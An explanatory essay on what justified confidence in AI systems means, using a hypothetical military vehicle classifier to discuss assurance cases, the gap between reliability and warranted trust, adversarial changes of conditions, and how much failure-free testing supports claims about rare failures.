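# Justified confidence in AI systems and the predictability of their failures in high-stakes use

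## What does "justified confidence" in an AI system mean?

Confidence in an AI system is belief that the system will do what someone claims it will do. That confidence is justified when its strength matches the available evidence and argument. The term "justified confidence" comes from systems assurance, the part of engineering concerned with showing that complex systems are dependable enough to use, and US defence bodies have applied it to AI since at least 2021. Justified confidence differs from reliability because users of a system with a good record may still lack a sound basis for relying on it in the next case.

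Suppose an army buys an image classifier, a program that labels the vehicles in drone pictures ("lorry", "rocket launcher") and recommends some of those vehicles as targets. Before delivery, testers ran it on 1,000 pictures whose contents they already knew, and it got 980 right. The officer who uses it knows it scored 98 per cent, but doesn't know which kinds of pictures it gets wrong.

Now suppose that 25 of the 1,000 test pictures were foggy. If the 20 errors were spread at random, the officer faces about one chance in fifty of a wrong label, whatever the weather. If all 20 were on foggy pictures, the classifier made no mistakes in clear air and got only 5 out of 25 right in fog. The score is 98 per cent in both cases. In the second case the officer ought to disregard the classifier in fog, but could not work that out from the score.

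The example is close to real concerns. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, also imagine a target recogniser that does well in clear weather and fails in fog. On the officer's role, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

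Some terms, with the classifier as the illustration. Reliability is how consistently a system performs its intended function under stated conditions. The 98 per cent is a measure of reliability, and the conditions are whatever the test pictures happened to contain. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can fail, described by what goes wrong and under which conditions; "labels lorries as rocket launchers in fog" would be one. The operator is the person who uses the system to do a job, here the officer. Test and evaluation is the collection and analysis of evidence about how a system behaves, which people use to decide whether it is fit for its purpose. (Military documents often add verification and validation and shorten the whole to TEVV.)

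Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, whether or not that willingness is warranted. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the system that would make depending on it warranted for a given use. Tate (2021) gives an example of an effort to build trust alone in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. When American Airlines put the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may well have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators as evidence about the redesigned aircraft.

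Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well when used correctly, dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and is dependably used correctly by the people it is meant for. The last condition is easy to forget. He cites software for reading medical images, which helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, it raised costs without improving detection rates, and some patients did worse. The experiments with physicians did not reveal these problems, and testing the software alone would not have either.

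### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "justified confidence" is older than the current interest in AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *System Assurance* defines the term as "the justified confidence that the system functions as intended" and contains no exploitable vulnerabilities, and attributes this definition to a 2008 defence-industry source. According to *System Assurance (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, NATO used the same words in an engineering document of February 2010.

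AI writers usually rely on a slightly different definition, from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1. Its current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". In the 2008 wording, assurance was the confidence itself. Now it is the grounds for that confidence, so anyone who says a system is "assured" has to be able to produce something that others can inspect. The claim can also now be any sufficiently precise statement about the system, including an unfavorable one, and not only that it "functions as intended".

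ISO/IEC/IEEE add that stakeholders generally need such grounds before they depend on a system, especially a complex or novel one, and that the more they depend on it, the stronger the grounds should be. An army that uses the classifier to recommend targets needs stronger grounds than one that uses it to sort archive photographs. They also say that work which only reduces uncertainty can be worthwhile even if the estimate does not change. If the testers ran another 10,000 pictures and the score was again 98 per cent, the classifier would be no better, but the army would have better grounds for its decision. The standard does not cover how to measure any of this.

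The phrase reached AI policy mainly through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government on AI and defence and used the phrase as a chapter title in its 2021 final report. In a summary of that chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the Commission cites the 2019 edition of the standard and argues that justified confidence matters in practice because leaders will not adopt, and operators will not use, AI systems that routinely fail to work as designed or are unpredictable in ways that do serious harm. It says those in charge will have to answer the question "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" for their own circumstances.

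Justified confidence is hard to achieve, according to NSCAI, because current AI systems are often brittle at the edges of their competence, and "it is difficult to anticipate their competence boundaries". The Commission acknowledged in a footnote that ordinary software and people have limits too, but said there is less science about why, when and how AI fails. It also judged that the testing methods used for older systems cannot give the needed assurance. One modest remedy it suggested is a label stating the narrow task for which a system was designed and tested.

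That was written in 2021, and the models have changed a great deal since. But a related problem, the lack of history to guide testing, does not depend on any particular model. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop on AI and justified confidence in the Army on 28–30 September 2022. In the proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology compares AI with radar. Radar testers decide what to test by drawing on some 80 years of incremental changes, performance tests and operator experience. AI testers have very little such history to draw on. A developer who replaces one model with a quite different one every few months probably makes this worse, even if each new model is better than the last.

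Not everyone uses "assurance" in the same way. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 makes it one of four pillars of US policy on AI for national security. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) summarises this pillar as ensuring that systems are reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and protected from interference. Those are properties of a system, whereas assurance in the standard's sense would be whatever justifies believing that the system has them.

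### Claim, evidence and argument

Engineers set out grounds for confidence in an assurance case, a structured set of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. For the classifier, a very small one might run as follows:

- Claim: on clear daylight pictures from this type of drone, over the next twelve months, the classifier will label at least 95 per cent of vehicles correctly.
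- Evidence: the testers' results on the 975 clear-air pictures.
- Argument: the test pictures came from the same camera over the same kind of country, and the developer never trained the classifier on them, so results on them are a fair guide to results on the officer's pictures.

The claim is much more specific than "the classifier is 98 per cent accurate". ISO/IEC/IEEE define a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits the value of some property, and the uncertainty about it, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. The figure of 95 per cent is lower than the test score because luck can affect the score on a finite test, by an amount that depends on the number of pictures. The claim doesn't cover fog, so someone who wants to use the classifier in fog needs another claim and other evidence.

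Evidence can include the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. Tate describes test and evaluation as the activity that produces the evidence an assurance argument needs, which implies that evaluators should decide who has to be convinced of what before they design the tests. A test designed without a claim in mind may still produce a number, like the officer's 98 per cent, but it can be hard to say afterwards what the number supports.

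The argument is the part that people most often leave unstated, and most of the doubt about the classifier concerns it. Under the standard's strict definition, an argument is valid only if the truth of its premises would guarantee the conclusion, and sound only if the premises are also true. Test pictures alone can't guarantee anything about future pictures, so a valid argument needs a further premise, roughly that the officer's pictures will resemble the testers' in every respect that affects the classifier. If the army then moves the unit from dry plains to a river delta, the software and test results stay the same, but the premise may now be false, and the officer is no longer justified in relying on the score. The classifier might still do well in the delta, but the officer would have no grounds for thinking so. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between a reliable method and a justified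 belief.

Because the claim is open, people can also have justified confidence that a system will do badly. If the classifier got 20 of the 25 foggy pictures wrong, the testers have decent grounds for claiming that it is wrong more often than right in fog like that. Browne and Bailey use the term more narrowly, as one of five criteria that a military AI system should meet before deployment. They define it as evidence-based assurance that the system will perform its function reliably and within acceptable risk, with an understanding of its failure modes. This makes sense as a test for deployment, because strong evidence that a system does not work is no reason to field it. The wider sense is more useful here because the officer lacks a well-supported claim about how the classifier performs in fog.

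### Whose confidence, in which claim, for which use

Confidence is always somebody's, it is confidence in a particular claim, and the claim matters because of some use. "Is the classifier trustworthy?" has no answer until these are filled in. The people around a single system make different decisions and so need different claims:

| Who | What they decide | A claim they need |
| --- | --- | --- |
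| Developer | Whether to release this version or keep working on it | The classifier meets its specification on pictures absent from its training data |
| Tester | Whether the results will carry over to the field | The test pictures cover the weather, terrain and vehicles of the intended use, with enough of each to reveal a weak spot |
| Commander | Whether to authorise the classifier for this operation | In this region and season, with these officers, wrong recommendations will be rare enough given what one would cost |
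| Operator | Whether to act on this recommendation now | This picture is of a kind that the classifier usually gets right |

The commander's claim can be justified when the operator's is not, even if both people have the same evidence. If fog is rare in the region, the commander may be right to authorise the classifier on its average performance, but the operator would still be wrong to follow it on a foggy morning. At the National Academies workshop, Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania made a similar point about a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the true one 95 per cent of the time. Because the guarantee is an average over all cases, the set could miss the true answer every time for a group that makes up less than 5 per cent of the population.

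Tate criticises writers who blur these needs. He quotes a 2020 paper on military testing in which Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz say that testing should "build trust" with both the commander who deploys a system and the operator who decides whether to hand it a task. Tate thinks the commander needs assurance, meaning enough justified confidence to authorise the system in specified contexts, given the risks and benefits. The operator needs appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. That depends on interface design, training and familiarity as well as test results. Tate's distinction seems right, because test reports could give the commander enough confidence to authorise a system without helping the officer in the example decide when to rely on it.

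Justified confidence also depends on what the system is used for. Browne and Bailey consider an error rate of 5 per cent in ideal conditions, perhaps higher in edge cases, and ask whether the AI is controlling a lethal weapon or only making recommendations. That error rate might be tolerable in a system that makes recommendations but not in one that controls a weapon. Even then, the system is safe only if the person receiving the recommendations can tell good ones from bad.

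Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, described an ideal case to the National Academies workshop. In it, designers and testers know the system's performance boundaries and likely points of failure, and change the design so that unavoidable failures do not endanger the user. Operators learn the system's abilities and limits in training and get information about its performance through the interface. Commanders and policymakers understand the risks of what they authorise. This ideal assumes that someone can find the performance boundaries, which the Commission had called difficult.

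Three questions follow. First, what grounds are enough for confidence? This includes whether a good record will do and how much testing it takes to support a claim about rare failures. Second, Scharre assumes that someone can know in advance where a system will fail. Does a system have to fail in foreseeable ways to deserve trust, or is it enough that it fails rarely? Third, if the testers do find out about the fog, what does the officer have to know about it, and in what form, to make a better decision with a picture on the screen and little time?

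## Why is a reliable system not automatically one we are justified in relying on?

A system can work well without giving anyone grounds to rely on it, as the vehicle classifier might in the river delta. Conversely, an aid with a poor score can be useful to someone who knows where it makes errors.

| | Justified confidence | Unjustified confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable system | Testers tried the classifier on thousands of pictures from the region and season where the army uses it, and it rarely erred in any weather. | The army moves the classifier to a delta where nobody has tested it. It happens to work there. |
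| Unreliable system | An aid labels 70 per cent of vehicles correctly. Its users know which kinds of pictures it gets wrong and ignore it on those. | An officer follows the classifier in fog because it scored 98 per cent. In fog it is usually wrong. |

The users of the 70 per cent aid trust it only on some kinds of picture, and this narrower confidence can be very useful. Suppose that 650 of 1,000 pictures show vehicles in the open and 350 show vehicles under trees. The aid gets 637 of the first group right (98 per cent) but only 63 of the second (18 per cent), which makes 700 in all. An officer working alone gets 80 per cent of each group right. An officer who knew only the aid's overall score would do best to ignore the aid. But one who knows that it does badly with trees can accept its labels in the open, judge the rest by eye, and expect about 917 correct answers (637 + 280), compared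 with 800 for the officer alone and 700 for the aid alone.

These numbers are invented, and only experiments can show whether real operators manage to follow such a rule. The aid could also be described as reliable in the open and unreliable under trees, but people usually quote the overall score, which would have led the officer to throw away a useful tool.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) takes the same idea further. It describes a hypothetical model that answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern. For example, it might score loan applicants correctly more often in some groups than in others. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, users can anticipate whether the model is right about a given applicant, even though its performance hasn't changed. If it were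 right for 90 per cent of homeowners and 10 per cent of an equal number of tenants, users could reverse its answers for tenants and be right 90 per cent of the time overall.

### How a good record can fall short

A system's record may come from conditions that differ from those of its next use. Jacovi and his co-authors use the term "extrinsic trust" for trust that rests on a system's behaviour and not on its inner workings, much as a patient might trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. They argue that this is really trust in the evaluation. Test data can support it only if they accurately represent the process that produced them, that process hardly changes over time, and the measure of success captures what the user wants from the system. The second condition can fail even if the army never moves, because its test pictures will go out of date if the enemy repaints its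 lorries.

Data from actual use are the most realistic evidence, according to Jacovi and Miller, but nobody controls which conditions they include. A unit might wait months for fog, for example. Testers can instead assemble a set of foggy pictures, but results on those pictures wouldn't show how well the system does its ordinary work, so an army would probably want both kinds of data.

A record can also average over different kinds of case, as the 98 per cent score did with clear and foggy pictures. The rarer the bad cases, the less they affect the average. If one picture in 1,000 were foggy, the classifier could get all of those wrong and lose only a tenth of a percentage point. In a note to *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) suggests that models with high statistical reliability may be the worst predictors, because they are likely to miss improbable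 events. This seems too strong, since a high score doesn't make a model worse at rare cases. But it can make people less inclined to look for them, and finding rare failures takes far more testing than estimating an average.

Finally, most records count failures without weighing them by severity. Suppose two classifiers each label 1,000 pictures. Classifier A is 95 per cent accurate, and all 50 of its errors are rocket launchers labelled as lorries. Classifier B is 99 per cent accurate, and all 10 of its errors are lorries labelled as rocket launchers. If an attack on a civilian lorry is 100 times as bad as a missed launcher, A's errors add up to 50 units of harm and B's to 1,000. An army under rocket fire might weigh the two errors very differently, but it would still have to choose the weights itself, because an accuracy percentage counts every error equally.

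### What makes trust warranted

People may also trust a good system for reasons unrelated to how good it is. Jacovi and Miller define trusting a system as believing that it will keep to a "contract" and accepting the risk that it won't. A contract is any stated expectation, such as "labels vehicles correctly" or "does not discriminate by race". A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it, and trust is warranted if that capability causes the trust. The test is whether changing the capability would change the trust.

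Their example is a model with a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good models and good interfaces. But if a user trusts the model because of its interface, making the model worse would not reduce that trust. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model never fails. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

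This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, then secretly handicap it, improve it or replace it with one that is always right, and measure the trust again. The size of the change would indicate how much of the trust was warranted. Jacovi and Miller call research on warranted trust underdeveloped, but they cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust.

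We can apply the same test, as a thought experiment, to the officer with the classifier. If the developers made the classifier worse on every kind of picture, its score would fall and so would the officer's trust. That trust is therefore warranted for the contract "usually right on pictures like the testers'". But if they made it worse only in fog, even a complete failure there would lower its score by at most 2.5 percentage points, because so few of the test pictures are foggy. The officer's trust would hardly change, so very little of it is warranted in fog.

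Trust can be warranted without being justified confidence. Suppose someone watches a good system succeed three times and becomes certain that it will never fail. Their trust passes the causal test because the system's capability helped cause it, but three successes are far too little evidence for certainty. How strong the trust should be depends on the amount of evidence.

### The case for relying on tested accuracy

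Reliabilist philosophers would dispute part of the table. According to process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't.

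On the simplest version of this view, an officer who believes the classifier in the untested delta is justified, because the classifier is in fact reliable there. The table's example of unjustified confidence in a reliable system would then be a mistake. This may be a good account of knowledge, but it is not much help to an army deciding whether to take the classifier to a new delta, because nobody can tell before the move whether it will work there.

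In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a version closer to what engineers do. They write about computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to follow and check. Philosophers call such processes epistemically opaque. If justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast. Durán and Formanek hold that scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism.

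Unlike Goldman, they also ask for reasons to think that the process is reliable, and they name four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with the world.
- Robustness analysis, which asks whether differently built models agree. In their example, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, though they differed by 5 to 10 per cent on how much of the population it would affect.
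- The history of successes and failures with the techniques used to build the simulation.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

Each source has to be reliable too, so a scientist who relies on a verification method must be able to defend it. Durán and Formanek call this a "retrospective reliability chain" and admit that they can't say where it ends. In practice it presumably ends when the people responsible are satisfied, which is one reason the same evidence can be enough for one use and not for another.

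They say that much of their argument extends to other uses of computers, provided that the right methods are in place. Some of those methods are weaker for a trained classifier. It has no equations written in advance to define what a lorry looks like, so there is less to verify. Several classifiers may agree because their developers all trained them on clear-weather pictures, in which case they will all be wrong in fog. Validation against the world is still possible, and most of the justification has to come from it.

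Alex London, a philosopher who writes on medical ethics, argued in 2019 that this is often enough. *Putting explainable AI in context* summarises his view as the claim that accuracy makes the need for explanations less pressing or even moot. London is responding to people who want doctors to avoid "black boxes", systems whose workings people cannot understand. (More exactly, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* separates not knowing how training produced a model from not knowing why the model gives a particular answer. Most users would care more about the particular answer.)

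London points out that medicine has always used black boxes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Careful trials showed that such treatments worked. An experienced doctor's judgement is often opaque too, and much harder to test than a computer program.

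London's stronger argument is that relying on explanations has done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed the theory was false. Researchers design new drugs around theories of how a disease works, but roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If doctors choose a less accurate diagnostic system because they can understand it, some patients who would otherwise have been treated will go undiagnosed.

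*Putting explainable AI in context* cites two replies to London. Grote and Berens object that machine learning finds only correlations, so systems nobody can interpret are dangerous and could make patients lose trust in their doctors. Rudin argues that an interpretable system could in principle replace any inexplicable one. Rudin's argument, if correct, weakens London's position less than it might seem, because he could accept an equally accurate interpretable system. The worry about patients concerns whether they will trust a system and doesn't settle whether they should.

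A harder case for London is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go without intensive care might have killed people. London replies that the model was right about the risk of death under standard treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it for a question on which nobody had tested it. This seems correct, but somebody still has to notice that the two questions differ, and one way to do that is to look at what a model has learned.

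London wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which testers have confirmed its accuracy. He wants developers to test it on data from varied settings and look for conditions in which it fails. He also wants hospitals to compare it with existing care before they adopt it and to keep checking it afterwards. A record that met these demands would avoid most of the shortcomings described above.

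### When conditions change, or an enemy changes them

London's rules can therefore handle some changes in conditions. If a hospital starts to admit a different kind of patient, it must test the system again under those rules. This works as long as someone notices the change and there is time for new tests. A military unit that crosses into unfamiliar country may neither notice the change nor have time to test, and its enemy has reasons to make its situation worse.

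David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* that an adversary can make a system fail by changing its surroundings, without breaking into it. For example, pieces of tape on a stop sign can make many self-driving cars' vision systems read it as a speed limit sign. Danks expects every weapon to have such weaknesses and enemies to try very hard to create the situations that expose them.

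This undermines average scores in particular. In the example where all the errors fell on foggy pictures, the classifier was wrong about 80 per cent of the time in fog and never in clear air. With fog in 2.5 per cent of pictures, its overall error rate was 0.8 × 0.025, or 2 per cent. If smoke affects the classifier as fog does, and the enemy finds out and covers half its vehicles with smoke, the error rate rises to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The classifier has not changed, and the testers measured it correctly, but they assumed that the share of bad pictures was fixed when the enemy could choose it.

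Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, distinguish two kinds of trust. One depends only on whether a thing is predictable or reliable, and is suitable for equipment. The other depends on understanding the values, beliefs and dispositions of whoever or whatever one trusts, and they argue that confidence in untested conditions requires this second kind. In the slides of a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call the two "thin" and "thick" trust. Thin trust means knowing what something will do and works only in known contexts, while thick trust means knowing why it will do it and can carry over to new ones. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle but thick trust in each other, because no training can cover every situation they will meet in battle.

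Roff and Danks consider autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator's intervention, respond to changes of context and make plans. Soldiers can't easily have thin trust in such a weapon, since it may do something new even in a familiar setting. Thick trust is also difficult, because the weapon has no human beliefs or desires and soldiers are unlikely to know what it has instead. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for near-future weapons, more autonomy leads to less trust.

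They suggest three remedies: a specialist who handles the weapon much as a dog handler works with a military dog, training in which the whole unit works with the weapon from boot camp or on low-stakes missions, and a new way of developing and buying weapons so that everyone involved understands them. A British training card, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, gives their remedies somewhat differently, as better training, transparent design and continuing evaluation. The card leaves out the handler, which is a pity, because the handler shows what sort of understanding could help. A dog handler knows little about the dog's brain but has watched the dog in many situations and learned what distracts it, what frightens it and how it behaves when tired.

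So London disagrees with Roff and Danks less than he seems to. He denies that users need to know a system's mechanism, whereas they want users to know its dispositions, which people can learn largely by observation. Knowing the mechanism helps mainly when it lets someone extend what they have observed. An officer who has seen the classifier fail in fog knows to ignore it in fog. If the officer also knows that it fails because fog blurs the outlines of vehicles, that is some reason to distrust it in smoke and dust before anyone has tested it there. The explanation might be wrong, as the surgeons' theory was, so it gives better grounds for caution than for confidence.

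London's position therefore holds where the conditions of use stay close to the test conditions and someone can check that they do. Much of medicine is like that, and so is some military work, such as sorting archive photographs. An average from past tests supports little confidence against an enemy who is looking for weaknesses. The army also needs to know how the system behaves in the worst conditions the enemy could arrange.

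### Plans that have no right answer

Judging a system by its reliability assumes that someone can eventually find out whether it was right. Pfaff argues that nobody can do this for many of the tools armies are now adopting. He accepts reliability as a standard for classifiers, because an operator can in principle check whether a vehicle was a rocket launcher and have the model retrained if it was not. He thinks the standard works much less well for generative AI that drafts plans, predicts what an enemy will do or recommends actions. The best available plan may still fail, and one based on a spurious correlation may succeed.

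Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data and computing power help to find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. Identifying vehicles is a puzzle, while working out an enemy's intentions is a mystery. He also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. If that is right, making an AI more reliable could make the person and machine together less safe, even for puzzles.

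Pfaff proposes "fit" in place of reliability and applies it to the staff and the software together. He asks whether they pick out and present the relevant information, arrive at plausible explanations of what is happening, and revise those explanations after feedback. Commanders would reassess fit in each round of decisions and watch for signs that the system's picture of events is becoming less accurate. He compares this to hunting, in which predators need to catch enough prey to survive but not every animal they chase.

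Pfaff is right that a plan can't be scored like a label, mainly because nobody sees how the rejected plans would have turned out. But mysteries contain many puzzles, such as whether the enemy will attack across the river by Friday. Events will settle such predictions, and an army that records a few hundred of them can see how often the tool was right. Fit needs evidence too, because a commander who believes that the staff and software are adapting well could be mistaken. Supporting that belief would take a record of earlier rounds, which again raises the question of whether the next round will resemble them.

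Pfaff's commentary is one scholar's opinion, not Army policy, and it presents no trial in which judging fit led to better decisions than judging reliability. For now, an army would find it easier to justify narrower claims about a planning tool, such as that it never routes convoys over bridges too weak to carry them.

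## How much testing does justified confidence need?

If the vehicle classifier labels 2,995 test pictures without a mistake, the army can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it mislabels fewer than one in 1,000 pictures of the same kind. Showing that the error rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many pictures, and showing that a system meets the failure rates required in aviation would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing. The calculation relies on assumptions that often don't hold for AI agents, which work through many steps and can carry memories from one job to the next.

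### Tests without a failure

Let p be the probability that the classifier fails on a picture, so it gets a picture right with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the probabilities for the next, it gets n pictures right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

A classifier that fails on 1 picture in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of getting 100 in a row right (0.99¹⁰⁰), so 100 clean results are weak evidence against a failure rate that high. At 299 pictures the chance drops just below 5 per cent. Testers who see no failure in 299 pictures can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

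In general, testers need (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n must be at least about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one failure occurs, testers must add the chance of exactly one failure. The condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, which requires a longer test.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failure, 95% confidence | With no failure, 99% confidence | With one failure, 95% confidence |
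| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | about 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 47,400 |

Testers have to choose a row and column before they start. Suppose they plan 2,995 trials, see one failure, and then extend the test to 4,740. A classifier that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has two chances to pass, and passes about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

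The 95 per cent means that a classifier with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass at most one time in 20. It isn't the probability that a classifier which passed fails less often than that. If developers submit 90 classifiers that fail 1 time in 1,000 and 10 that never fail, about 4.5 of the 90 and all of the 10 will pass, so nearly a third of those that pass will fail 1 time in 1,000.

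Many AI tests are too small to support strong claims. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model responds harmfully to fewer than 1 in 100 prompts takes 299 prompts with no harmful response, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a 2026 analysis of eight prompt sets used to test models for harmful output, finds that seven have at least 299 prompts but the largest has only 2,100. A model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 would get a perfect score on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, 59 per cent of the time. A perfect score there supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 174. Robot tests are often smaller still. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, 20 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 13.9 per cent, and 50 show that it is below 5.8 per cent.

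All this assumes that testers notice every failure. If their checks catch only half of the failures, 2,995 clean results support a bound of about 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. If the checks always miss some kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal it.

### Conditions that the test leaves out

If about 300 of the 2,995 pictures were foggy, the bound for fog alone would be about 1 in 100. If none were foggy, there would be no bound for fog, because a classifier that failed on every foggy picture would still have passed.

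Medical researchers use the same arithmetic. If nobody in a drug trial suffered a particular side effect, they take 3/n as the upper limit on its frequency, where n is the number of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that they can do this separately for age and sex groups. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases could rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 overall, but if only 60 of the patients were over 80, it could rule out only rates above 1 in 20 for that group.

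The overall bound also depends on the mix of conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes that testers estimate how often each condition will occur in use and re-weight their results to match. Re-weighting helps, but it can't make up for missing tests. If only 30 of the 2,995 pictures were foggy, the bound for fog is about 1 in 10. In a river delta with fog half the time, the classifier could fail on about one picture in 21 overall, even though the original test seemed to support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

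Testing every combination of conditions separately soon becomes impractical. With three kinds each of weather, terrain, season, time of day and vehicle, there are 243 combinations, and bounding the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 for each would take 727,785 trials without a failure. Testers can instead choose a smaller set that includes every pair of conditions, which takes as few as 11 combinations in this example. This is a good way to find faults that two conditions cause together, but it doesn't give a 1 in 1,000 bound for each combination and may miss a fault that needs three conditions at once.

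Testers can also estimate the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure they haven't seen before. An old method, the Good-Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If ten kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 runs, the chance is about 1 per cent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often testers check it and whenever they stop. On records of AI agents' behaviour, it was tighter than bounds based on Good-Turing. Such a bound applies only under the test conditions, and it doesn't predict what the new failure will be or how much harm it will do.

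### Failures too rare to test for

Civil aviation rules require some aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, which would take about 342,000 years if they tested a single copy.

The requirement is not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft may have many critical systems. They worry that engineers could meet the requirement without any way of knowing that they had.

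A Bayesian calculation starts with an observer's belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. If the observer starts with no opinion, the probability that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will last another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 95 per cent chance of lasting another 53. An observer who wants even odds that the program will last a million hours, after testing it for 1,000, has to start with a belief almost as strong as that conclusion, so nearly all of the confidence comes from something other than the test.

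Testing can take too long even when many copies of a system run at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running, testers should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. They add that such systems usually cost too much for testers to run more than ten copies.

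Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs and estimated that finding just the last fault that had to be removed to meet the aviation target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

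Engineers might instead have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about 3 times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every team, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing that a single program fails rarely enough.

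### What other evidence can add

If testing can't supply enough evidence, the rest has to come from elsewhere, such as the developer's good record. Someone who starts with no opinion of a development method, then sees ten successful products out of ten, would give the next one an 11/12 probability of success. That is useful evidence, but an army would not want a 1 in 12 chance that a critical system is unsuccessful. The estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

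Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may still be wrong about the world, and a trained classifier has little specification to check it against. Proof is more promising for simple parts around the classifier, such as a rule that blocks any recommendation without a location.

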